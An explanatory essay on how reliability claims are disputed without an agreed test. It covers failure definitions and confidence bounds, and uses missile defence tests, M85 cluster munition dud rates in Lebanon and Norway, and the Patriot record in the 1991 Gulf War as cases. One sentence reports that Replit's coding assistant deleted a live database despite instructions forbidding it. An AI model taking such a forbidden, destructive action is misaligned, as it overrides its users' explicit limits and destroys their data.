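# Disputes over whether an AI system is reliable when there is no agreed test

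## What a reliability claim contains and how it can be tested

A system is reliable if it consistently does what it should in the conditions where people use it. A reliability claim puts this in a form others can check by specifying what the system will do, how often and under what conditions. States, companies and campaign groups have argued over such claims for weapons, aircraft, driverless cars and AI models. More data may not settle these arguments, because the parties often also disagree about what counts as a failure, which test is fair and who may examine the system.

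An invented example shows most of the difficulties. A railway orders automatic barriers for its level crossings under a contract that allows failures in at most 2% of closings. The manufacturer tests ten barriers, twenty closings each, during a mild week in May. The barrier is down before the train arrives all 200 times, but six times it comes down later than the safety rules allow. Both the manufacturer and the train drivers' union read the log correctly. The manufacturer reports no failures and declares the contract met, while the union counts the six late closings as failures, a rate of 3%, and declares the barriers unfit.

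### The parts of a claim

The manufacturer and the union use different failure definitions, meaning rules for which outcomes count as failures. The manufacturer says a barrier fails if it is still up when the train comes, while the union says it fails if it closes late. The contract uses the word "failure" without defining it.

The same dispute has arisen over real test records. The US Missile Defense Agency, which develops interceptors meant to hit warheads in flight, defended its record with an "endgame" success rate, which leaves out tests that failed before the interceptor's final approach. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *An Assessment of the MDA's 'Endgame Success' Argument*, objected that faults can occur in any phase. When failures in every phase were counted, the success rate for interceptors designed to hit warheads in mid-flight fell to 41%. The Arms Control Association's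 *Debunking the Missile Defense Agency's 'Endgame Success' Argument* gives the count as 11 of 27 tests. An engineer may have good reason to ask how often the homing works once an interceptor reaches its final approach, but protecting a city requires every phase to work.

A claim must also state its operating conditions, the circumstances in which it is meant to hold. The barriers closed properly in May, but they may fail in winter if the line runs through mountains where hinges freeze. The claim must also state the exposure, which is the number of trials, hours, miles or uses over which people count failures. The failure rate is failures divided by exposure, and the unit affects how serious it sounds. At a crossing that closes fifty times a day, failing on two per cent of closings is the same as failing about once a day, which sounds worse.

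A failure rate means little without a stated confidence level, because a short lucky run can make a poor system look good. The usual form is an upper bound at 95% confidence, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results. The claim must also name a version of the system. If the manufacturer updated the barriers' control software after the 120th closing, for example, only the last eighty closings would be direct evidence about the barrier on sale.

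Reliability is easy to confuse with capability, safety and predictability. Capability is whether a system can ever do the task, so a crossing barrier shows it by closing properly once. Safety is about harm. A barrier that often sticks in the down position is unreliable but mostly delays motorists, while one that rises in front of a train once in ten years may kill someone. Predictability is whether anyone can tell in advance when the system will fail. If a barrier fails only in hard frost, the railway can post a guard on frosty mornings, but it would not know when to post one if the barrier failed equally often at random.

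Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. Across 15 models, they found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly, and some of their twelve metrics measure predictability and safety. They keep safety out of the overall score, however, because an average could hide catastrophic harm that an agent does 1% of the time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the same pattern, in which most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic. A low failure rate is therefore poor evidence about how bad the worst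 failure will be.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the next. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

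Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show a failure rate below 1%, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure (exactly 299). Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million. Each failure increases the number of trials needed, so for the same 1% bound, a tester needs 473 trials with one failure and 628 with two.

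By the manufacturer's definition, none of the 200 closings failed, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate, within the contract's limit of 2%. But if only the eighty closings since the software update count, the bound rises to 3.7%, and the manufacturer has not shown that the barriers meet the contract. By the union's definition, six of the 200 closings failed. At the same confidence level, that is compatible with a true rate as high as just under 6% or as low as about 1.3%, so the union has not proved that the barriers exceed the limit, and the manufacturer has not proved that they stay within it. The verdict then depends on the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses when the evidence is insufficient.

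A strict burden of proof can lead buyers to reject systems that are reliable enough. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half of a 1% limit, has only about a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, so a buyer who requires that result will reject most systems of that quality. Short trials can make a system look more reliable than it is. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure, and a seller who runs three such series and publishes only the best has about a 75% chance of reporting a perfect score. Testers therefore write a test protocol, which sets out in advance what they will test, how, how often and how they will score the results.

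All this arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent, the conditions are like those of use and the system stays the same.

Trials are often less independent than the size of a sample suggests. The manufacturer closed each of ten barriers twenty times. If the danger is a defective motor that would stop a barrier from closing every time, twenty closings of one barrier provide little more evidence than one. The effective sample is then ten, and ten trials without a failure give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate.

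Testing in unrepresentative conditions is a worse problem, because more trials do not fix it. If one closing in ten takes place in frost, and the barriers fail in a fifth of those closings and never otherwise, their true failure rate is 2%. A tester could run 10,000 closings in May, see no failures and calculate an upper bound of 0.03%. Software is especially prone to this problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* warns that even a slight change in operating conditions can cause new and unexpected errors. For an AI agent, the change may be only in the wording. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, rankings of agents and decisions to deploy them also vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties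 and the judge used for scoring.

Systems do not stay the same, because parts wear out and developers change their products. Developers often run tests to find and fix faults, and each repair improves the system but makes the earlier test results out of date. Philip Coyle, then the Pentagon's director of testing, told Congress in 2000 that the early missile defence trials served to teach the developers as much as possible. *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (Spinardi, 2008) reports that Coyle also said the results could not have supported a decision to deploy even if every trial had succeeded.

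### Judging a test by its result

Anyone can see whether the barrier at a level crossing is down. Testing is harder when nobody has an independent sign that the test worked. The sociologist Harry Collins named this problem the experimenter's regress, and *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018) traces it to fieldwork that began in 1972 among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. Experimenting is a skill, and the surest way to tell whether someone has done it properly is to look at the result. If people disagree about what the right result is, they can argue forever about whose experiment was good.

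The case that Collins studied began with Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland, who hung up a large aluminium bar, isolated it from outside vibration and wired it to register the tiny shaking that a passing gravitational wave would cause. In 1969 Weber claimed to have detected about seven peaks a day. Six other groups built detectors and found nothing. According to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Weber found fault with all six experiments, and Weber's critics found fault with five of them. When Collins asked scientists how they decided whom to believe, the answers included the size and prestige of the experimenter's university, inside information, a history of past failures and nationality. Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could establish which findings were valid. Feiten points out that this does not follow, because scientists may use poor criteria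 even when good ones exist.

The regress does not always arise. It was avoided in another case Collins studied, in which a physicist struggled to build a type of powerful gas laser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* quotes Collins's explanation that the laser could vaporise concrete, so everyone agreed on when one was working.

The regress arises in a dispute over reliability because each side judges the test by its opinion of the system. When the system passes a trial, people who trust it think the trial was sound, while people who distrust it think the test was too easy. When the system fails, those who trust it blame clumsy testers. Another trial of the same kind therefore changes nobody's mind.

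The main reply is calibration, which means first trying the instrument on a case where the answer is known. A physicist with a new spectrometer, which splits light into its component wavelengths, can check that it reproduces the known lines of hydrogen before trusting it on an unknown substance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), co-written by Collins's long-standing critic Allan Franklin, argues that this is how physicists settled the Weber affair. The critics fed pulses of known energy into their own bars and detected them, but Weber's method of analysis could not pick out such pulses. They also ran Weber's preferred method on their own data and still found no waves. Other evidence against Weber included a programming error that had produced false coincidences between two detectors, and a report of coincidences in data that turned out to have been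 recorded four hours apart.

Collins answers that calibration need not have ended the argument, because Weber could have denied that an artificial pulse mimics a gravitational wave. One researcher did object that an electrical pulse pushes on one end of the bar, whereas a gravitational wave would act on all of it. Franklin grants that the substitute signal was open to question here but considers the case unusual, because in most experiments the substitute is clearly adequate. Boyd's *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* defends calibration more generally, on the grounds that it uses a signal other than the one the experimenter is looking for and relies on procedures that earlier work has established. Justification has to stop somewhere, and in practice it stops at tentative assumptions, but scientists can revise these if later results show them to be wrong.

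Franklin and Boyd seem to have the stronger argument, at least for practical purposes. Calibration does not silence a determined critic, but it lets people investigate whether a pulse acts on the bar as a wave would, instead of arguing hopelessly over whether the whole experiment was any good. The researcher who objected to the electrical pulses tried to investigate this by building a small rotating bar to disturb the detector through gravity itself. For the railway, calibration would mean slipping a few barriers with known defects into the trial without telling the examiners which they were. If the examiners passed them, both sides would learn something about the trial, whatever they thought of the product.

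### Whether a test resembles use

A sensitive, correctly scored test can still measure the wrong thing. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie made this point about missile testing in 1989. Drawing on MacKenzie, Spinardi writes that confidence in a weapon "hinges on judgements of similarity" between flight tests and real use. A successful test flight is evidence of how a missile would perform in war only for those who accept that the test resembles war in the ways that matter.

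Spinardi applies this to the American system of ground-based interceptors, built to destroy a warhead in space by colliding with it. In a typical flight test, the defenders knew what the target was, what decoys would accompany it, and when and from which direction it would come. The target carried a satellite-navigation transmitter or a radar beacon because no suitable radar could track the early part of its flight unaided. After two preliminary flights in 1997 and 1998, the office in charge reduced the number and complexity of the decoys. Critics said it did so because the interceptor could not tell realistic decoys from a warhead. Coyle told Congress that the large decoy balloon looked so unlike the warhead in infrared that the interceptor could easily tell them apart.

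A hit under these conditions is good evidence that the interceptor can collide with a warhead, which is hard to do, but weak evidence that it can pick out the warhead when an enemy is trying to deceive it. The general running the programme similarly described the tests as mainly a demonstration of the collision. The two sides largely agreed about what had happened in the tests but disagreed about how much it proved. The disagreement continued after those early tests. After a successful interception in May 2017, the Missile Defense Agency called the test "exactly the scenario" to expect in a nuclear attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *May 2017 Missile Defense Test Was Not Held Under Real-World Conditions* (2018) rejected that description.

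Publicity can make tests less informative. Flight tests of missile defences also serve as what Collins calls "public experiments", performances meant to convince politicians and voters. Spinardi argues that after a series of failures, and with the system already deployed, the agency moved towards less demanding tests because it feared another visible failure. Supporters of early deployment had promised that having the system in place would allow more realistic tests.

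No test matches actual use in every respect, so a critic can always point to some difference. The objection is worth taking seriously when the critic can explain how the difference would cause failures, as with frost in a hinge or a decoy with the heat signature of a warhead, because testers can then add that condition to the next trial. Field data, the records of how a system performed in actual use, avoid this problem, but they don't exist for some systems, such as defences against nuclear missiles. Where they do exist, someone still has to decide which events were failures.

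### What a dispute may lack

The railway and the union have not agreed on what counts as a failure. They could still write a definition, but each now knows which wording would decide the dispute in its favour, which is a good reason to settle the definition before a trial. In the missile defence case, the parties lack an agreed test. They can agree on the number of hits and still disagree about whether the targets were realistic.

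In other disputes the problem is access. Outsiders cannot examine the system, its logs or the test data, or question the developer's staff. The union needed the logs to learn of the six late closings, and the software history to learn that 120 of the 200 closings came from an older version. Weber's critics had exchanged data and analysis programs, so they could check each other's work and try out his method. An outsider who has only the developer's summary can do none of this and has to decide how far to trust the developer.

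## Cluster munition failure rates in tests and in the field

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters many small explosive charges, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. A bomblet that lands without exploding is a dud, and it can remain dangerous for years. In April 2007, the spring after a war in South Lebanon, a woman in the village of Aynata died when she disturbed a buried dud while working in her garden.

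That year more than 90 states were negotiating a treaty to ban cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians", and much of the argument was about failure rates. Almost all of them were willing to ban older bomblets, but they disagreed about newer ones with a self-destruct mechanism, a second fuze meant to explode the bomblet if the first one does not. Several manufacturers and governments said these newer bomblets failed less than 1% or 2% of the time in tests, and wanted the treaty to exempt them.

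The argument centred on the M85, a bomblet that Israel Military Industries had developed to avoid the high failure rates of American designs. It was reputed to be the most reliable bomblet available, and it was the only self-destruct bomblet with a documented record in war, from British use in Iraq in 2003 and Israeli use in Lebanon in 2006. If the M85 left too many duds, other self-destruct bomblets would probably do no better.

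In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) investigated how the M85 submunition had performed in combat. Colin King, a former British Army bomb disposal officer, ran the consultancy C King Associates. Ove Dullum was chief scientist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Grethe Østern advised Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines and unexploded bombs, on cluster munitions. The Norwegian foreign ministry paid for the work. Both Norway and Norwegian People's Aid opposed the exemption, so the study's sponsors had a stake in its findings, as did the sponsors of the manufacturers' tests.

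### How the M85 is meant to explode

An artillery shell of the type used in Lebanon carries 49 M85 bomblets, each weighing about 300 grams. The gunners set the shell to open 400 to 600 metres above the ground. The shell spins fast in flight, and the spin helps arm the bomblets. A ribbon unfurls from each one, and air drag on the ribbon unscrews the striker, a pin that will later hit the detonator. A slide then moves sideways and brings the detonator under the striker, which arms the bomblet. The slide's movement also lights a slow-burning charge.

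When the bomblet lands, the striker should hit the detonator and explode the bomblet. If that fails, the slow-burning charge should set off the detonator about five to seven seconds later.

If two fuzes each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, both will fail only one time in a hundred. The M85's second fuze gives less protection than this, because neither fuze can work until the bomblet has armed and both need the same detonator. King and colleagues counted at least 20 faults that could stop the bomblet before either fuze could work.

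### Counting duds in South Lebanon

Israel fought the armed group Hezbollah in South Lebanon for 34 days in the summer of 2006. The local mine clearance centre used Israeli press reports to estimate that Israel had fired about four million bomblets of all types. It considered an overall failure rate of 25% realistic, which would mean about a million duds. Most of the bomblets were older American models. Israel did not publish the number of M85s it had fired, so researchers could count M85 duds but could not calculate a failure rate from them.

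King and colleagues used debris to estimate how many submunitions had fallen on a site. Each shell left an empty casing, usually a crater where the casing landed, and a base section that fell off when the shell opened. By mapping these remains, they could often tell how many shells had opened over the site. They multiplied that number by 49, the number of submunitions in each shell, and compared the result with the number of duds. A specially trained team searched the ground for duds, first by eye and then with detectors to a depth of 20 centimetres, and photographed each one and recorded its position.

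The researchers listed 107 places where Israel had fired either the M85 or a similar bomblet that lacks a self-destruct fuze. They confirmed 19 as M85 sites and examined six of these in detail. At three of the six, the debris was clear enough for them to calculate a failure rate.

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 4 | 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
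| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The figure for CBU 804 is a minimum. The team left out three duds that the Lebanese army said it had removed, because nobody could confirm where they had been. King and colleagues also thought it likely that only three shells had opened over the site, which would raise the rate to about 13%.

They also left out every shell that did not open properly. At CBU 601 Alpha, three more shells hit the ground unopened or opened far too low, leaving 43 duds among their 147 bomblets. Counting these would double the site's failure rate to 25%. The US Missile Defense Agency used a similarly narrow definition of failure when it ignored interceptors that failed before their final approach. In Lebanon, however, the weapon's critics chose the narrow definition, and it weakened their own case. The definition was a fair way to judge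 the bomblet alone, but it counted only six of the 49 duds that a farmer at the site could have encountered.

King and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in their sample. They learned of the sites from reports of duds. If 1% of bomblets failed, about six shells in ten would leave no duds, and nobody would have reported those strikes. The average failure rate for all the M85s in Lebanon may therefore have been lower than 10%. The Mines Advisory Group, a British clearance charity, estimated a rate of 1.5% to 3% at another site after a brief search, though it expected a full search to find more duds.

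Even so, this bias cannot plausibly explain the results if the true failure rate was 1%. At that rate, the 392 bomblets in the table would have left about four duds, but they left 42. If failures were also independent, a shell would leave six or more duds, as the one at CBU 601 Alpha did, about once in 100,000 firings. The real odds are less extreme, because all the bomblets in a shell undergo the same spin and may fail together. Eight shells are too few to give a reliable average for the war, and King and colleagues did not offer one. The results do show that failure rates near 10% occurred with a bomblet whose supporters were promising 1%.

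Weaker evidence from Iraq also suggests that M85s failed more often than assumed. British commanders there had assumed a failure rate of 0.74%, which would have left about 760 duds from the 102,802 M85s they fired. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked in the area recalled usually finding two or three duds per shell, and sometimes four, which would mean a rate of 4% to 8%, or between 4,000 and 8,000 duds. Human Rights Watch argued at the time that the promise of a low failure rate had "lulled" British forces into taking less care with the weapon.

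### What the Norwegian tests measured

Norway had a stock of M85s and a policy that no more than 1% of its bomblets should fail. Then the press reported that British M85s had failed at a rate of 2.3% in a 2005 test in Norway, and that Norway's own had failed at a rate of 2.04%. The defence minister ordered a larger trial. In the autumn of 2006 the army fired 192 shells, containing 9,408 M85s, at a firing range in the mountains at Hjerkinn, where sensors recorded the time and place of every explosion. The trial left 104 duds, a failure rate of 1.11%.

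This test was very large by the standards of the field, but it could not settle whether the true failure rate was above or below 1%. Even if every failure was independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.93% to 1.30%.

The average also combined results from two sizes of propellant charge. The bomblets' failure rate was 0.92% with the smaller charge, which would have met Norway's limit, and 1.47% with the larger one. A larger charge makes the shell spin faster and throws the bomblets out harder, so one can crush the fuze of the next and jam its slide. Failures increased noticeably once the spin exceeded about 160 revolutions a second. King and colleagues estimated that the high charge gunners normally use for this type of shell would spin it at 185 to 195 revolutions a second, but they did not know which charge Israeli gunners had used in Lebanon.

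The ground at Hjerkinn also made the bomblets seem more reliable. The range is flat and covered in hard gravel, which jolts the striker enough that the impact fuze nearly always works and the self-destruct fuze is rarely needed. In the whole trial, only 35 bomblets armed but did not explode on impact. The self-destruct fuze set off 26 of them, a success rate of 74%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 60% to over 85%.

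Without the self-destruct fuze, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%. The trial therefore gave a good estimate of how often M85s fail on gravel, but a poor one of how well the self-destruct fuze works, the feature supporters wanted the treaty to reward. In mud, snow or thick vegetation, many more bomblets would have depended on that fuze.

Hard ground probably does not explain much of the gap between Norway and Lebanon, because the soil at the Lebanese sites was mostly hard and stony too. Faster spin is a more likely cause, and faulty explosives may be another. About half of the Lebanese duds that King and colleagues analysed were armed, compared with nine of the 104 in Norway, so both fuzes had failed in a much larger share of the Lebanese duds. In some of those, the slow-burning charge had begun to burn but had not set off the bomblet.

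### Failure rate and hazardous dud rate

Some manufacturers and governments wanted to count only the armed duds, which they called "hazardous" or "dangerous", and treated the rest as harmless. In an invented example from King and colleagues, an army tests 5,000 bomblets and 350 become duds, a failure rate of 7%. Only 35 of those duds are armed, so the "hazardous dud rate" is 0.7%. A treaty would ban this bomblet if it limited the failure rate to 1%, but allow it if it limited the hazardous dud rate to 1%. Germany proposed a limit on the hazardous dud rate in May 2007.

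Germany's definition had some basis in engineering. In an unarmed M85, the detonator is out of line with the striker, and a spring-loaded pin holds the slide in place. The manufacturer said this pin prevented anyone from arming a dud by hand. The Norwegian army and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment also believed that unarmed duds were safe. Norwegian People's Aid later recounted that the researchers designed a series of tests they expected to prove it.

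The researchers put unarmed duds from the 2006 firings in cement mixers for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling and transport. Of the 133 duds, 32 exploded (18 of 93 M85s and 14 of 40 bomblets of a German type). They also dropped duds from 12 metres onto a steel floor, which set off 2.4% of the M85s and 6.3% of the German bomblets. In another test, they held M85s containing no explosive by the ribbon and hit them with a hammer, and found that one light blow could be enough to arm them.

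These tests showed that the German proposal was wrong to count unarmed duds as no danger at all. The finding is more convincing because the people who ran the tests had expected the opposite. In the example of 5,000 bomblets, if 24% of the 315 unarmed duds would explode under rough handling, the number of hazardous duds rises from 35 to about 111, or 2.2% of the bomblets, which is above the proposed limit. The results do not mean that a quarter of unarmed duds would explode if a child picked them up, because half an hour in a cement mixer is harsher than anything most duds will go through, and the drop test suggests that a single knock seldom sets one off.

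Israel Military Industries claimed a hazardous dud rate of 0.06% for the M85. In a letter to an Australian Senate committee in February 2007, it compared this figure with the rates of 20% to 40% that the United Nations had reported for American bomblets. The United Nations rates included all duds, not only the armed ones included in the company's figure.

A rate as low as 0.06% is also hard to prove. By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, a tester would need 4,992 bomblets with no armed duds to show it at 95% confidence, 7,905 with one armed dud, or 10,491 with two. The Norwegian trial found nine armed duds among 9,408 bomblets, a rate of about 0.10%. Bomblets that met the manufacturer's figure would produce at least that many armed duds about 12% of the time, so the trial neither confirmed nor refuted the claim for firings onto gravel. In Lebanon, about 10% of bomblets failed and half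 of the duds were armed, so the hazardous dud rate was around 5%, more than 80 times the manufacturer's figure.

### Why the treaty has no failure threshold

By late 2007 the negotiators had several proposals for exempting the newer submunitions. A British draft would have banned only submunitions without a self-destruct or similar "fail-safe" mechanism. Other proposals added a maximum failure rate, usually 1%.

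A limit on failures restricts weapons according to how many unexploded submunitions they leave on the ground, whatever their design, and gives manufacturers a reason to build better fuzes. Governments that would refuse to give up cluster munitions altogether might accept such a limit. A ban based on design could outlaw a very reliable weapon because of how it was built.

King and colleagues replied that nobody would be able to verify compliance. Failure rates depend on the gun, the propellant, the age of the ammunition, the weather and the ground, and no test can cover every combination. Leon Springer, who directed the US Army's fuze management office, told a meeting of experts in 2007 that tests "cannot economically consider all use conditions". In 1999, Norway planted spruce trees on the range to make its trials more realistic. None of the trees caught a bomblet, and the testers concluded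 that vegetation made no difference, but olive trees in Lebanon caught large numbers. During the 2006 trial, the army stopped firing for a day in high winds because the noise interfered with the acoustic sensors. Wind may well affect how bomblets perform, so the pause excluded a condition that gunners would meet in war.

More realistic tests would also be dangerous and expensive, because somebody has to find every dud in the mud or undergrowth afterwards. They would have to be large, too. To claim a failure rate below 1% after firing 10,000 bomblets, a country could have no more than 83 duds. Many countries do not own enough of these weapons to fire thousands in a trial.

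Most manufacturers and governments did not publish their test data, and outsiders could seldom tell how they had calculated a failure rate. The British defence ministry, for example, combined the 2.3% result from Norway with the 0.74% from its acceptance tests on new ammunition and reported an overall rate of 1.9%. If a treaty had set a limit on failure rates, each government would probably have certified its own weapons.

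A treaty could have solved some of these problems by fixing the propellant charge, the number of bomblets and the permitted number of duds, and testers at Hjerkinn had shown that they could count explosions accurately with sensors. Such a test protocol would have ended arguments about averages and sample sizes. But conditions on a gravel range would still have differed from those in war, and the M85's failure rate at the Lebanese sites was about ten times the rate in the Norwegian trial. The strongest argument against a threshold is therefore that tests do not represent conditions in the field.

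Even a verified failure rate of 1% might have been too high, because it would still have left about 40,000 duds in South Lebanon. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Landmine Action, who edited the study, suspected that governments had chosen 1% because it was the best that manufacturers could achieve in tests, without working out how many civilians would be harmed.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in May 2008, does not set a failure rate. It bans cluster munitions in general, but Article 2 excludes from the definition weapons that have all five of the design features it lists, which are meant to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". The M85 has none of these features.

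| Requirement in Article 2 | The M85 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions in each munition | 49 in each shell of the type found in Lebanon |
| Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms | About 0.3 kilograms |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Falls wherever the shell scatters it |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Has a slow-burning charge instead |
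| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs out | Has no such feature |

An inspector can check the first two requirements by counting and weighing, and most of the rest by examining the design, without firing thousands of bomblets. Some room for dispute remains. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) is devoted to whether certain target-seeking weapons comply. A weapon could also meet all five criteria and still fail often, though it could leave no more than nine duds.

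The rule affected countries that had invested in self-destruct fuzes. France withdrew its Ogre shell, which held 63 self-destruct bomblets, in connection with signing the treaty, according to *Unacceptable Harm*, Borrie's (2009) history of the negotiations.

Design rules also address a danger that a failure threshold would not have covered. The preamble, quoted in the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) background paper, commits members to ending casualties from the use of these weapons as well as from duds. An M85 that works perfectly sprays lethal fragments for 10 metres or more around it. According to Mines Action Canada (2026), cluster munitions are known to have killed or injured 1,063 people in 2025, 946 of them in attacks and 117 by remnants. Most of those casualties would have occurred even if no bomblet had ever failed.

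### The dispute since 2023

The United States, which never joined the Convention, began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in the summer of 2023. It said the shells had a failure rate of no more than 2.35%. In *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, Norwegian People's Aid replied that at least 20% was more realistic, based on its experience of clearing the same bomblets in Iraq and Lebanon.

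The shells were reportedly M864s, each of which holds 72 bomblets without self-destruct fuzes, according to Militarnyi's *Cluster munitions of war in Ukraine*. A thousand of these shells would leave about 1,700 duds at the American rate and at least 14,400 at the Norwegian organisation's rate.

The American figure came from tests, and the M85's performance in war had already differed widely from its test results. Older American bomblets have also failed more than 2.35% of the time in tests. Human Rights Watch reports a test failure rate of 5% to 23% for the M77, a related type fired from rockets. The higher estimate is uncertain too, because clearance teams see the duds but rarely know how many bomblets an army fired. But it is closer to the field data, including the United Nations figures that the M85's manufacturer had quoted, so it is probably the better guide to the scale of the problem,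 though not to the exact rate. A survey like the one in Lebanon could narrow the range, but researchers would have to carry it out in a country at war.

Lithuania, which borders the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, then became the first member to leave the Convention. Its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025 (Kyiv Independent, *Lithuania exits Convention on Cluster Munitions*). In its formal notice, Lithuania said there had been "significant advancements" in the technology since 2008 and that new safety and self-destruct mechanisms "minimize humanitarian concerns".

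Governments that defend these weapons also point out that every kind of explosive leaves some duds, but their most persuasive argument is military need. Ukraine wanted cluster munitions for use on its own territory because they are effective against trenches, as Popular Science's *The terrible history behind cluster munitions* describes. Russia was already using them there. A country in that position can argue that, because its own people will have to live with the duds, it is entitled to decide that losing the territory would be worse. It can also cite the M85, which left significantly fewer duds in Lebanon than the older American bomblets did. On this view, a 10% failure rate may be acceptable in a war of survival, and governments don't need to claim a rate of 1%.

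Norwegian People's Aid re-released the 2007 study in September 2025 with a new foreword answering Lithuania. The organisation argued that the comparison with ordinary explosives leaves out the number of duds. If 10% of 500 single-warhead missiles fail, they leave 50 duds. At the same failure rate, 500 missiles carrying 950 bomblets each leave 47,500. The organisation accepted that all ammunition is useful to a country under threat, but said that guided missiles, modern shells and target-seeking submunitions could now do the same job with less danger to civilians. This answers the military argument only for armies that can get enough of those alternatives in time.

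The foreword also said that no cluster munition on the market or in development meaningfully changed the conclusions about the M85. The organisation could not prove this. A few months later, it called for researchers to carry out a *Study of the contemporary types of cluster munitions with self-destruct mechanisms*, and wrote in the call that nobody had published an independent analysis of how the new mechanisms performed in real conditions.

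The claim of a failure rate under 1% had returned by February 2026, when the press reported that the Pentagon was buying "advanced" cluster munitions from an Israeli state-owned company. Israel had signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026). The United States and Türkiye have since disclosed plans to transfer more cluster munitions to Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). The Convention on Cluster Munitions still has 112 full members.

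Norwegian People's Aid presented the new study's results to those members in Laos on 16 September 2026. According to its *Landmines* (2026), the researchers had found no clear evidence that new technology had overcome the basic humanitarian problems of cluster munitions. The organisation had asked them to compare manufacturers' claims with the available evidence from battlefields, not to search strike sites and count duds. A lack of clear evidence that the new fuzes work is weaker than evidence that they fail, so the finding counts against the weapons mainly for those who put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. For members of the Convention, a better fuze alone would not make a weapon like the M85 legal, because its bomblets would still be too small and too numerous.

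## Patriot missile success rates in the 1991 Gulf War

During the Gulf War of January and February 1991, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the US Army tried to shoot them down with Patriot interceptors. No army had used a defence against ballistic missiles in combat before. Television crews filmed the night-time explosions, and viewers thought they were watching Patriots destroy their targets. On 15 February President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer: "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!" The Army had abandoned this claim by the time the Christian Science Monitor recalled it in *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992).

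The Army put Patriot's success rate at 96% in March 1991, 69% in May 1991 and 59% in April 1992, changing only how it scored the same engagements. Two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied the news videos and found no evidence that Patriot had destroyed a single warhead. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, who were members of an American Physical Society panel, reviewed the dispute in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999).

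In the Gulf War, people roughly agreed on the number of incoming missiles but had few records of what happened when a Patriot reached one. This differs from Lebanon, where researchers could count the duds but had to estimate how many bomblets had fallen.

### How Patriot was meant to work

Patriot entered service in 1982 as a defence against aircraft. Engineers later rewrote its software to track ballistic missiles and gave the interceptor a new fuse and heavier fragments. The United States had three of these improved interceptors when it began sending forces to the Gulf in August 1990, and 480 by January 1991.

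The interceptor can destroy its target without colliding with it. A ground station steers it head-on towards the incoming missile, and a small onboard radar sets off its warhead just before the two pass. The explosion throws out 50-gram pellets, which are likely to destroy the target only within 5 to 10 metres. An interceptor that finds no target blows itself up. People on the ground therefore could not tell whether a flash in the sky was a hit, a miss or a self-destruction.

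The Iraqi missile was a modified Soviet Scud. Iraqi engineers had doubled its range to about 600 kilometres by lengthening the fuel tanks and cutting the warhead from about 1,000 kilograms to 300. Many broke up on the way down, so the warhead fell, sometimes in a spiral, among pieces of fuel tank and other debris. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, the Army launched 158 Patriots during the war, at least 45% of them against debris or false targets.

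About 80 Scuds came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia. The Army counted about 44 Patriot engagements, 16 over Israel and 28 over Saudi Arabia, though the exact figures are still classified. An engagement covers all the interceptors fired at one Scud, usually two. If one of the two destroyed the Scud, the success rate would be 50% per interceptor but 100% per engagement.

The 44 include the Scud that destroyed a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, although the battery there did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes the failure to fire to a software error that grew as the system ran. After more than 100 hours, the battery's radar was searching for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. The Army scored this engagement as a failure.

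### Missing records

Crews did not routinely attach recorders to Patriot's control stations, apparently because they feared the devices might cause malfunctions. An operator could press a button to print tracking data for a single moment, but had to remember to do so during an attack. Late in the war the Israelis attached portable recorders to some batteries, but these recorders captured only three engagements.

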